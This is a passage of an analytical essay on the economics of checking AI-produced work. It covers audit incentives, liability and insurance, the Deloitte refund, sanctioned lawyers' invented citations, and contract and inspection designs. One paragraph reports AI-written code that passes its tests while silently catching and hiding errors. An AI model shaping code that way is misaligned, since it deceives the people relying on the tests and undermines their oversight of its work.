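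Who receives the results also matters. If the second reviewer reports to the law firm, the firm can ignore the findings. If the firm chooses the second reviewer, it is again picking its own checker. In Gujarat, the back-checkers worked for colleges that had nothing to gain from the auditors or the factories.

### Why KPMG asked its auditor for a discount

Company audits look a lot like Gujarat's ordinary system. The company pays the auditor and has a large say in who gets the job, though investors and lenders rely on the result. Duflo and colleagues say that in every market they know of, the audited party hires its auditor directly. When the US Congress rewrote the country's audit rules in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the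 idea. Gujarat's experience suggests that it might not have been enough, because factories there already had to change auditors at least every three years and could choose another lenient one.

Randomly assigning company auditors would be harder than assigning pollution auditors that way. A new auditor has to learn the company's accounts, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They also note that large audit firms have more reputation to lose than Gujarat's small ones, though they think recent US history shows that reputation doesn't reliably keep reports honest without a regulator.

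AI has also led to a dispute over audit fees. Grant Thornton UK audits its larger rival KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting firms. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), reprinting a Financial Times report, says that in 2025 KPMG International argued that AI was making the audit cheaper and threatened to find another auditor unless the fee fell significantly. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000.

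Nobody has suggested that the discount made Grant Thornton check less carefully. But KPMG could demand the discount because it could replace its auditor, and Gujarat's factories had power over their auditors for the same reason. KPMG also sells audits, and its own clients can now make the same argument for a discount.

Most companies haven't won such discounts. The Irish Times cites a survey by Ideagen Audit Analytics in which average audit fees rose over the previous year in every European country covered except one. Hood (2026), in *Audit*, also reports higher fees and fewer clients in the US trade press. Grant Thornton says its fees reflect the cost of both people and technology, and KPMG International says that building and running AI systems can add costs. Both could be right, but auditors that have just paid for new software also have an interest in making these claims.

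KPMG's 2026 trial of AI auditing gives some idea of what people still have to do. About 100 AI agents reviewed the accounts of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, alongside an ordinary audit (Umesh (2026), *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*). Two partners, a director and more junior staff spent four months building the agents, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*. The head of KPMG's UK audit practice said the AI went deeper than the human team and sometimes asked "better questions" (Kobie (2026), *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*). People still had to instruct the agents, supply data from earlier audits, check the work throughout and sign off on the results.

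Running two audits of the same accounts is a useful test and much more thorough than a 20% back-check. But KPMG ran both audits and decided what to say about them. KPMG also can't afford to run every audit twice, and Kobie reports that the technology can't yet handle thousands of audits.

### Whether anyone measures the effect on quality

If AI improves audits, someone should be able to show it. In 2024 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, asked the six largest audit firms how they tested and managed automated tools, including some that used AI. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that none of the firms had formal monitoring to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality. Firms that tracked usage did so mainly to count users for software licenses. Most had sound procedures for testing tools before release, but a tool that works in testing can still make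 auditors who rely on it less careful.

The firms said they were working on better monitoring, and may have made progress since. In March 2026 the FRC published what it called the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI (FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026)). According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), firms should monitor their tools for unexpected behavior and effects on audit quality, and reviewers should watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four safeguards: good design, testing before release, staff training, and human review. It leaves firms to judge how much of each they need, so a firm can decide to spend less on human review.

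The FRC also inspects finished audits. The 2026 results covered 116 audits, and 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). These inspections are the closest that company audit in Britain comes to back-checking, and their great advantage is that the regulator does them, not the company. But the inspectors examine the auditor's own files, whereas the colleges in Gujarat took the measurements again. A careless audit with tidy paperwork is therefore more likely to pass an FRC inspection than a check that repeats the work.

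A steady 79% isn't much evidence about AI, either. AI may have had no effect on quality, or improvements in some audits may have offset problems in others. To find out, the regulator would need to know how much each audit relied on AI and how much time people spent checking the AI's work.

### When a lower fee means less checking

In Gujarat, a buyer could see that something was wrong by comparing the price of an audit with the cost of doing one. An auditor who charges 24,000 rupees for an audit that costs 40,000 rupees to do is either losing money or not doing the work. AI makes this comparison much harder, because it reduces the cost of an honest audit by an amount that outsiders can't see.

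Suppose an auditor charges $100,000. Routine work such as matching invoices to payments costs $34,000, work that needs judgment costs $51,000, and the remaining $15,000 is profit. The client then negotiates the fee down 14%, to $86,000. The figures are invented, except for the 14% discount.

| Net saving from AI on routine work | Total cost if the judgment work stays the same | Profit at the new fee |
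|---|---|---|
| 50% | $68,000 | $18,000 |
| 10% | $81,600 | $4,400 |

In the first row, the client pays less and the auditor earns more, with no reduction in checking. In the second, the auditor can get back to a $15,000 profit only by cutting the judgment work by $10,600, or about a fifth. The client receives the same signed opinion in either case. Keeping the fee at $100,000 doesn't guarantee careful checking either, since no fixed fee does.

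A buyer who wants to know which row they are in could ask the auditor how many hours people spent on each part of the job before and after the fee cut. Comparing the number of problems the auditor found would be better, but a drop is ambiguous, because the company may have made fewer mistakes. Back-checking the same share of the work each year resolves the ambiguity by showing how many problems the auditor missed.

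Sometimes it makes sense to pay less for less checking. In the contract review, suppose the law firm offers to cut its price by $1,600 by having a second AI check 800 of the summaries, while people check only the other 200. The second AI misses 30% of the errors. If the first AI gets 5% of the summaries wrong, 12 errors get through and cost the buyer $6,000, far more than the discount. If it gets 1% wrong, an average of 2.4 errors get through and cost $1,200, so the buyer comes out $400 ahead. The law firm saves the same $1,600 in both cases, and unless the buyer asks how many summaries a person will read, it may not find out that there was a choice.

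## Who should bear the loss when checked work is wrong?

A buyer who can't see how much a reviewer checks could make the reviewer pay for errors instead of monitoring the checking. If the reviewer earns a flat $2 for each clause summary and owes the buyer $500 for every error that gets through, the reviewer gains from checking whenever the error rate p is above 0.4%, which is also when a check is worth its cost to the buyer.

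Unlike accuracy-based pay, this contract buys a careful review for $2,000 at any error rate, and the buyer doesn't need to know that rate. If an update to the AI cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, the reviewer's average cost of skipping a check falls from $25 to $5, but they keep checking. If the rate falls to 0.2%, the reviewer rightly stops checking and pays the buyer $1,000 for the two errors that get through.

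### When errors stay hidden

The reviewer pays only for errors that somebody discovers and traces to the summary. Suppose one error in five is caught this way. At an error rate of 1%, skipping a check then costs the reviewer $1 on average (1% × 20% × $500) and saves $2. The penalty would have to be at least $1,000 per discovered error to make checking worthwhile. The table gives the smallest penalty that works in other cases.

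| Error rate p | Every error comes to light | One in five does | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $200 | $400 |
| 1% | $200 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.4% | $500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |

Courts generally award what an error cost, which is $500 here, no matter how many other errors go undetected. The contract could name a higher sum, but courts in the US and England may refuse to enforce one that looks more like a punishment than a reasonable measure of what the buyer had at stake. The buyer would probably find it easier to catch more of the errors. If back-checks raise the share of errors found from one in five to one in two, skipping a check at an error rate of 1% costs the reviewer $2.50 on average, and a $500 penalty is enough.

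### Reviewers who cannot pay

Many contracts cap what a provider can owe, often at the size of the fee. With a $2,000 cap on this job, the reviewer never gains by checking, because skipping the checks saves $2,000, the most they could owe. If the cap is $4,000 and one error in five is discovered, the cheaper choice depends on the error rate. At 5%, a reviewer who reads nothing owes about $3,800 on average, so checking is cheaper. At 1%, they owe about $1,000, so skipping the checks is still cheaper.

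A reviewer with uncapped liability but too little money to cover the loss faces much the same incentives as one whose liability is capped. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, so they will take too little care and also take on risky work they should avoid.

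Both problems could arise in the contract review. Suppose the error rate is 5%, a careful reviewer catches four errors in five, and every missed error comes to light. The reviewer will miss about ten errors and owe $5,000, so a firm that can pay its debts has to charge at least $7,000 to cover the liability and the $2,000 cost of checking. A freelancer from whom the buyer could never recover more than $2,000 can bid $4,000. A buyer who picks the lowest bid then gets the reviewer who can lose the least, and who can also save $2,000 by reading nothing.

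How much this matters depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the reviewer pays whenever an error causes a loss, while under negligence they pay only if they took too little care. Shavell shows that a negligence rule keeps poorer people careful in cases where strict liability doesn't, because taking proper care removes their liability completely instead of making it less likely.

Suppose one summary covers the lease on the target company's headquarters, and an error in it would cost $100,000. A thorough review of that lease takes 20 hours of the reviewer's own time, worth $1,200, and cuts the chance of an error from 5% to 2%. That prevents $3,000 of expected losses, more than the review costs, so the buyer would want it. The table gives the reviewer's average cost, assuming that errors are always discovered and that a court can tell whether the reviewer did the work.

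| What the reviewer owns | Strict liability, careless | Strict liability, careful | Negligence, careless | Negligence, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| $30,000 | $1,500 | $1,800 | $1,500 | $1,200 |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $2,200 | $2,500 | $1,200 |

The reviewer with $30,000 does the thorough review only under negligence. Below $24,000, neither rule is enough.

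Shavell assumes that taking care requires effort rather than money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence does, because someone who might lose all their assets anyway gives up less by spending some of them on precautions. A freelancer who checks work personally fits Shavell's assumption better, while a law firm that pays wages for checking is closer to the case in the later paper.

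Shavell also considers several remedies. One is to require a minimum level of assets, which keeps out people with nothing to lose but also excludes some who would do the job properly. Shavell (2005) later examines this drawback. Another is to extend liability to someone who has money and some control over the work. In the contract review, the law firm would be liable for its freelancer's mistakes.

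### When the record becomes the product

Lawyers and other professionals in the US and Britain are mostly liable for negligence and don't guarantee a correct result. The buyer has to show that the reviewer fell short of a reasonable standard, and a missed error alone doesn't prove this, since careful reviewers also miss some. Because a court can't observe the review, it will rely on time entries, software logs and notes. A good record of the review therefore protects a reviewer from liability more than the review itself does.

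Suppose a reviewer can fake a check by opening each summary, waiting a little and clicking "approve". This takes $200 worth of time and leaves the same log as a careful review. Actually checking all 1,000 summaries costs $2,000, so faking saves $1,800. At an error rate of 5%, with one error in five coming to light, the buyer will have $5,000 in claims, and faking pays unless the claims succeed more than 36% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, the claims total $1,000, and faking pays even if every claim succeeds.

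Careful reviewers also bear a cost. If writing a note about each summary takes 30 seconds, the notes add $500 to the job and may not catch any errors. But a list of real corrections or a high score on planted errors is hard to fake.

A provider can also accept liability through a warranty, a contractual promise about the work. The provider might promise that the summaries are accurate, or only that a person checked each one.

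| Basis of the claim | What the buyer has to prove | Who bears errors that a careful review misses |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The summary was wrong, and the reviewer took too little care | Buyer |
| Strict liability | The summary was wrong | Provider |
| Warranty that the summaries are accurate | The summary was wrong | Provider, up to any cap |
| Warranty that a person checked each summary | Nobody checked it | Buyer |

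In each case, the buyer must also show that the error caused a loss if it wants more than a refund.

At an error rate of 5%, with the reviewer who catches four errors in five, a warranty of accuracy should raise the price from $2,000 to at least $7,000, and the buyer should get the extra $5,000 back in compensation on average. A company that buys several businesses a year can probably absorb ten wrong summaries more easily than a freelancer can. For such a buyer, the warranty is valuable mainly because it gives the provider a reason to check. A warranty that a person checked each summary is cheaper, but the buyer still has to find out whether anyone did.

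### What Deloitte paid back

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the system that penalizes welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic work that doesn't exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

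A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Deloitte then issued a corrected version disclosing its use of an OpenAI model and agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte (2025) apologized to the department in a letter on 14 October. According to CFO Dive, the refund was just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract price, and the department said it was updating the government's public contract register to show the refund.

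The refund was large compared with the cost of avoiding this kind of error. If the report cited 140 sources, and confirming that each one existed took ten minutes at A$200 an hour, the check would have cost about A$4,700. That was worth spending if there was even a one-in-twenty chance of having to repay A$97,000, and Deloitte's reputation was also at stake. It seems more likely that the people involved thought the references were fine, or assumed somebody else had checked them, than that anyone weighed the cost and decided not to check.

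But a partial refund doesn't compensate for the harm that bad advice can do. The department said the corrected report kept the same recommendations, so the harm may have been small here. If a report with invented evidence had led the government to change welfare payments, the cost could have been far higher than A$440,000, and a refund would have covered little of it. Deloitte might not have had to pay the rest. The footer of its apology letter reads "Liability limited by a scheme approved under Professional Standards Legislation." These Australian schemes cap the damages members of a professional body can owe.

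Detection also depended on luck, because the report was public and an expert chose to look up its sources without being paid. The lease summaries in the running example are confidential, so nobody outside the deal will read them.

### Lawyers who cited cases that don't exist

Courts have the most experience punishing people who approve AI work without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, in June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The case is one of the earliest entries in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database in which Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, records the tool, the outcome and any fine for each case.

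Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at about 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, some 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor that analyzed the database. The list includes people who represented themselves, so not every case involves a lawyer's mistake. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder.

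A fine can be much larger than the harm an error caused, so it can make checking worthwhile when ordinary damages wouldn't. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and looking each one up takes two minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. The check costs $200, so a $5,000 fine makes it worthwhile if skipping it carries more than a 4% chance of being fined. Invented cases should also be among the easiest errors to catch, since the lawyers on the other side have a strong reason to look them up.

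In September 2025, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations. It refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't pointed out the fabrications.

Because checks are so cheap, money probably isn't the main reason the count is rising. Many of these people seem to have believed the AI was reliable, and a lawyer who thinks p is close to zero won't check even when the fine is large. Some may have trusted tools sold for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. If the lower rate still held and each answer was independent, a brief relying on ten answers would be free of hallucinations only 16% of the time.

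UNC Law Library notes that one state in the southern US now requires court filings to include a signed statement that the authorities they cite exist. A lawyer can sign without looking anything up, but the requirement reminds them to check. It also makes a false signature easier to punish, since the lawyer can't claim that checking was somebody else's job.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the second date from 9 December.

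Several of its provisions affect the checking of AI work:

- A mistake by a third party doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes to the injured person. If a defective AI system leaves an allergy out of a patient's record and a nurse approves the record, the manufacturer can't use the nurse's approval to pay the patient less.
- A manufacturer can't exclude or limit this liability by contract, and warnings alone don't make a defective product safe. A notice telling users to double-check everything therefore wouldn't be enough.
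- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

But the directive gives the buyer of the clause summaries no claim. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use professionally. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or services as such, and a reviewer's checking would count as a service. It also doesn't treat information as a product, so courts may have to decide whether a wrong AI summary is a defect in the software or just wrong information.

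EU countries must write the directive into their own laws, and many were slow to do so. The law firm Covington (2025), in a post it updated on 17 August 2026, listed only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted laws. Eight other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills.

California has taken a narrower approach. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer defend themselves by saying that the AI did it autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It doesn't make anyone strictly liable, so a plaintiff still needs some other ground for a claim, such as negligence. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at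 fault. A law firm that can't blame the software has more reason to blame the freelancer who approved the software's output.

Companies that supply AI mostly use their contracts to limit what they owe. In the terms for individual users that it published in December 2024, OpenAI told users to evaluate the accuracy of outputs, with human review where appropriate, and capped its total liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for businesses also tied the cap to a year's fees. Drafting the 1,000 summaries costs the law firm $50, so if that is all it spends in a year, a cap equal to a year's fees would limit the supplier's liability to $50, against expected losses of $25,000 at an error rate of 5%.

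A reasonable argument for this is that the supplier doesn't know whether a summary concerns a parking space or a headquarters, while the law firm does and can decide how carefully to check. The argument is weaker when nobody checks. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% then saves the buyer $5,000 on this job, but a supplier that can lose only $50 has little reason to do so except to win customers.

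### What insurers will cover

Insurance could solve the problem of reviewers who can't pay. The buyer would get its money, and a freelancer could take on the job without risking ruin. But Shavell's model predicts that many reviewers won't buy insurance voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to bear.

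The model also predicts that insurance can make people less careful. If the insurer can see how much care the customer takes and sets the premium accordingly, the customer takes the right amount. If the insurer can't see it, a customer with full cover has no financial reason to take care. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear of this. An insurer can't tell any better than the buyer whether a reviewer read the summaries, but it could ask for planted-error scores. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors leaves two in the finished work, which would cause $1,000 in losses, while one who catches 40% leaves six, which would cause $3,000. If all those errors led to claims, the careless reviewer's premium should be $2,000 higher per job.

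Insurers currently focus more on avoiding AI risks than on pricing them precisely. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered AI errors by default because they didn't mention AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), this worries insurers because they have little record of past losses and because one fault in an AI system can produce thousands of identical claims at once.

The clause summaries illustrate the second problem. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms that each approve 1,000 summaries unread, and the AI is wrong 1% of the time. If every error leads to a claim, the insurer expects to pay $500,000, and the total won't vary much if the errors are unrelated. But if all 100 firms use the same AI and a bad update raises its error rate to 5%, the insurer owes $2.5 million.

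In January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. A wrong clause summary usually causes only financial loss, so it falls under errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for that kind of policy. It applies to content the customer generates with AI and to any failure to notice that someone else used AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A law firm with that exclusion could be uninsured if a freelancer secretly used a chatbot.

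In July 2026, it was unclear how many insurers would adopt the exclusions. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Insurance Journal that she expected the exclusions to spread quickly, though some insurers might instead charge extra to cover the risk. She also said that most AI lawsuits so far had concerned issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination. Insurers therefore can't learn much from those lawsuits about how often a careless review leads to a claim.

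A few insurers have started selling separate AI cover. Cowbell's policy for US businesses, available from 1 January 2027, applies when an AI tool produces inaccurate output or acts without required approval, among other events. The policy can cover the cost of correcting or withdrawing the output and notifying the people who received it, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Cover for correcting errors suits the clause summaries, because a wrong summary does no harm if somebody fixes it before the buyer relies on it. But a business whose insurer pays to correct its errors has less reason to find them before delivery.

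### Naming a person

A company can also put one person's name on each piece of AI work and make them responsible for it. The cockpit experiments by Skitka and colleagues suggest this can make people check more carefully. A named reviewer also can't assume a colleague has already checked the work, an assumption that may have contributed to what went wrong at Deloitte.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Passi and Singh make a similar complaint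 about approval prompts.

Suppose the law firm gives its named reviewer one eight-hour day to approve all 1,000 summaries, which is enough time to check only 240. At an error rate of 5%, the other 760 contain about 38 errors, which cost $19,000. Making the reviewer liable for them would be unfair and ineffective, because even a highly motivated reviewer couldn't check them all in a day. If the law firm owes the $19,000, it has a good reason to spend another $1,520 on checking the rest.

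One court took a similar view of AI errors. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (May 2025), a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who didn't know that AI had produced it. Nobody checked the citations, and several were wrong or invented. A court-appointed official ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 and chose not to penalize any individual lawyer.

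The reviewer can still fairly be held responsible for the 240 summaries they approved, if they were free to refuse any they hadn't had time to read. This only works if the law firm can't punish them for handing back the other 760.

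## What should a contract for checked AI work say?

If a reviewer has time for only 240 summaries and hands back the other 760, the buyer has to decide which summaries a person should read. A cheap test can help. Suppose software compares each summary with its clause for five cents, and flags 80% of the wrong summaries and 10% of the correct ones. If 1% of the 1,000 summaries are wrong, it flags 107, eight of them wrong. The table compares checking only the flagged summaries with checking everything, and shows what happens if the software catches only half the errors.

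| | Person checks all 1,000 | Software catches 80% | Software catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the software test | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Cost of a person's checks | $2,000 | $214 | $208 |
| Loss from errors left | $0 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Total | $2,000 | $1,264 | $2,758 |

With the better test, about 0.2% of the unflagged summaries are wrong, which is below the 0.4% threshold, so the buyer should not have a person read them. With the worse test, 0.6% are wrong, so a person should read them too. A person should read the unflagged summaries if the test catches less than about 65% of the errors.

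### Paying for a closer look

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) build a pay scheme on the same idea in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*. As in Velasevic and colleagues' contracts, the client can't see which model its AI provider has used. The client gets a rough signal of quality for free, decides whether to pay for a more accurate one, and bases the provider's pay on the signals it has seen.

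A test of this used 805 prompts and three older OpenAI models. The free signal was whether an answer ran past 250 characters, and the costly one was a human judge's comparison with a reference answer. An answer that beat the reference was worth $2 to the client. The best contract inspects only the short answers, paying 47 cents for each one the judge prefers to the reference, and pays 3 cents for each long answer. The client ends up with $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt.

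Length was informative because the cheaper GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o. The provider in the model can only choose which AI to run. A real provider could also tell the cheap AI to be brief, which would make length much less informative.

In a second case, on 500 software bugs, the rough signal was a few automated tests and the better one was a longer set. When tests are cheap, the client should run the longer set only if the provider passes all the first ones. As tests get more expensive, the client should run it only if the provider fails all the first ones, and eventually not at all. The best split in their data was three tests followed by 17. Saig and colleagues prove that if the two evaluations are independent, the best contract for getting the provider to use the top model pays for at most one result from each, which is simple enough to write down. If the evaluations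 aren't independent and there are many options, even finding a roughly optimal contract can be computationally intractable.

*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, uses the same model to study a client that inspects at random, for example by checking 10% of the code an AI delivers. In theory, the client can always do better by inspecting less often and paying more when it does, so there is no best contract.

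Either of two realistic limits solves this. The first is that pay can only go down after an inspection. The second is that the client can't commit to how often it will inspect, so inspecting must cost it no more than skipping the inspection. In the paper's example, always inspecting after a certain result costs 6.6 units. Random inspection costs 6.375 under the first limit and 6.315 under the second, a saving of 3% to 4%. The paper doesn't establish how large the saving could be in other cases.

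Once a reviewer has finished, a back-check of their work can't change how carefully they read, so the buyer saves money by canceling it. A reviewer who expects the buyer to cancel has less reason to be careful, so the buyer should pay for the back-check in advance.

Inspection can also cost as much as the whole gain from the work. In another of their examples, the work costs 1 unit and is worth 2, but only an inspection costing 1 can show whether the provider did it, so the client gains nothing. For the clause summaries, at an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who catches four errors in five prevents $4,000 of losses for $2,000 of reading. Proof that the reading happened can't cost more than the remaining $2,000.

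### Where a machine can replace the reader

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It works equally well whoever wrote the proof, so it rejects an AI's faulty steps too. Somebody still has to confirm that the theorem, as written for the machine, is the one the buyer wanted.

A test suite is weaker because it covers only the cases that somebody thought of. *AIRA* (2026) describes AI-written code that compiles and passes its tests but hides failures, for example by catching an error and continuing without reporting it. The tests often cover only the cases in which everything goes right. The evidence is engineers' observations rather than a measured rate, but it is a good reason not to let the AI that wrote the code write all the tests.

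*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only compare code with itself, not with what somebody intended. For the clause summaries, the outside standard is the original contracts. A second AI can notice that a summary leaves out the tenant's right to end the lease only if it reads the lease.

Even with the source in front of it, the second AI may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to be wrong in the same way, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel of ten AI judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that such a panel is worth:

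number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges this is about 3.5. At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five.

Paying for a better AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the cheap judge's confident errors, even when set to use more effort on each case, and combining a cheap judge with an expensive one helped only a little. Some of the "errors" may be cases where the human raters disagreed or followed conventions they hadn't written down. Still, a cheap test followed by an expensive one is worth much less if both fail on the same summaries.

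AI reviewers are most useful for checks that people don't do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the papers' code and found mistakes in it, and one said a human reviewer wouldn't have looked. But one scientist checked an AI's claim by asking another AI, and a second agreed with a claim but admitted they hadn't read all the code.

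Public records don't help much in telling good AI reviews from bad ones. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) studied AI reviews of AI-written code, and could describe what the reviewers did but not determine whether they were right. It calls for records that distinguish independent reviews from automatic ones by the same product. A buyer can get this information by requiring the provider to name the AI that drafted the work and the one that reviewed it.

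The buyer can also test the second AI. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For the clause summaries, these could be 100 corrected mistakes from the drafting AI's earlier jobs. If the second AI misses more than about 35 of them, a person still has to read the summaries it passes.

### What a contract can prove

*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) examines how precise a contract should be when evidence costs money. It separates the cost of foreseeing situations and writing terms for them from the cost of later proving a breach. Any drafting cost of the first kind, however small, makes the best contract coarse, with a limited number of tiers, while proof costs alone don't, even if they are large.

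Finer contract terms soon cost more to draft than they gain. If a contract already distinguishes levels of performance that are close together, the gain from adding another between them shrinks with the cube of the gap, while the drafting cost shrinks only with its square. Halving the gap cuts the gain to an eighth and the cost to a quarter. Higher stakes don't necessarily justify more precision, which could explain why billion-dollar contracts still rely on phrases like "best efforts" and "reasonable care".

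In their model, the buyer can prove a breach only with evidence that the promised behavior could not have produced. Approval of a correct summary doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a log of opened files. A low score on planted errors comes close. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors will correct 30 or fewer of 50 planted ones in about one job in 1,000. A reviewer who reads only half the summaries will correct more than 30 about as rarely. The contract can therefore define a careful review as a score above 30, without describing how to read a lease.

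The model leaves out forgery. In it, evidence depends on what the worker does, with some random error in one version, but a real reviewer can fake a log by clicking slowly. A buyer should tie payment only to evidence that a reviewer can't produce without reading, and leave the rest to "reasonable care".

### What governments require

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, put a new AI clause into effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when the government buys AI, but generally not when a contractor uses AI internally (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The March draft also covered AI "used by the contractor as part of performance of the contract" (Jenner & Block, *AI for GSA Contractors*). The final version wouldn't apply to a consultant that used its own AI tools to write a report for the government, as Deloitte did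 in Australia.

For AI that the government does buy, the clause includes some terms that resemble payment for verification. The government may test a model for truthfulness and stop using it at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any change that makes the model materially less accurate, but need only use "reasonable efforts" to make it accurate. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must also report a material violation within 72 hours and prove compliance with documents and subcontractors' attestations. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order's value toward the cost of shutting the system down.

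Britain mostly lets each buyer decide whether suppliers must declare their use of AI. The Cabinet Office's *PPN 017* (2025) tells central government departments how to handle AI in procurement. *PPN 017* kept the previous version's policy, according to Whittaker's *Improving Transparency of AI Use in Public Procurement*. The previous version says buyers "may wish to require suppliers to declare" AI they use to deliver a service.

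Australia's model clauses from March 2025 require more. A seller that uses AI to provide a service must get the buyer's approval for the AI system and check its outputs, according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025). The clauses aren't a complete contract, and buyers have to adapt them, as the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025) explains.

| | US clause (AI the government buys) | UK note | Australian model clauses (services) |
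|---|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier disclose its own use of AI? | Generally not | Only if the buyer asks | Yes, and get approval |
| Must a person approve the output? | The contractor must make reasonable efforts at accuracy | Left to the buyer | The seller must check outputs |
| What evidence of checking? | Compliance records and attestations | Left to the buyer | Left to the buyer's changes |
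| Does anyone sample independently? | The government may test the model | Left to the buyer | Left to the buyer's changes |
| Does money depend on it? | Capped shutdown costs | Left to the buyer | Left to the rest of the contract |

None of the three sets a price for checking or ties pay to how accurate the finished work is. Australia's plan for AI in its public service adds a standard term making consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used", according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The term makes it harder for consultants to blame the software but doesn't help a department find errors. In Deloitte's case, a reader found them. The larger penalty for Deloitte may be losing future work. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the Department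 of Finance was reviewing whether Deloitte should stay on its list of approved suppliers.

### A contract for the 1,000 summaries

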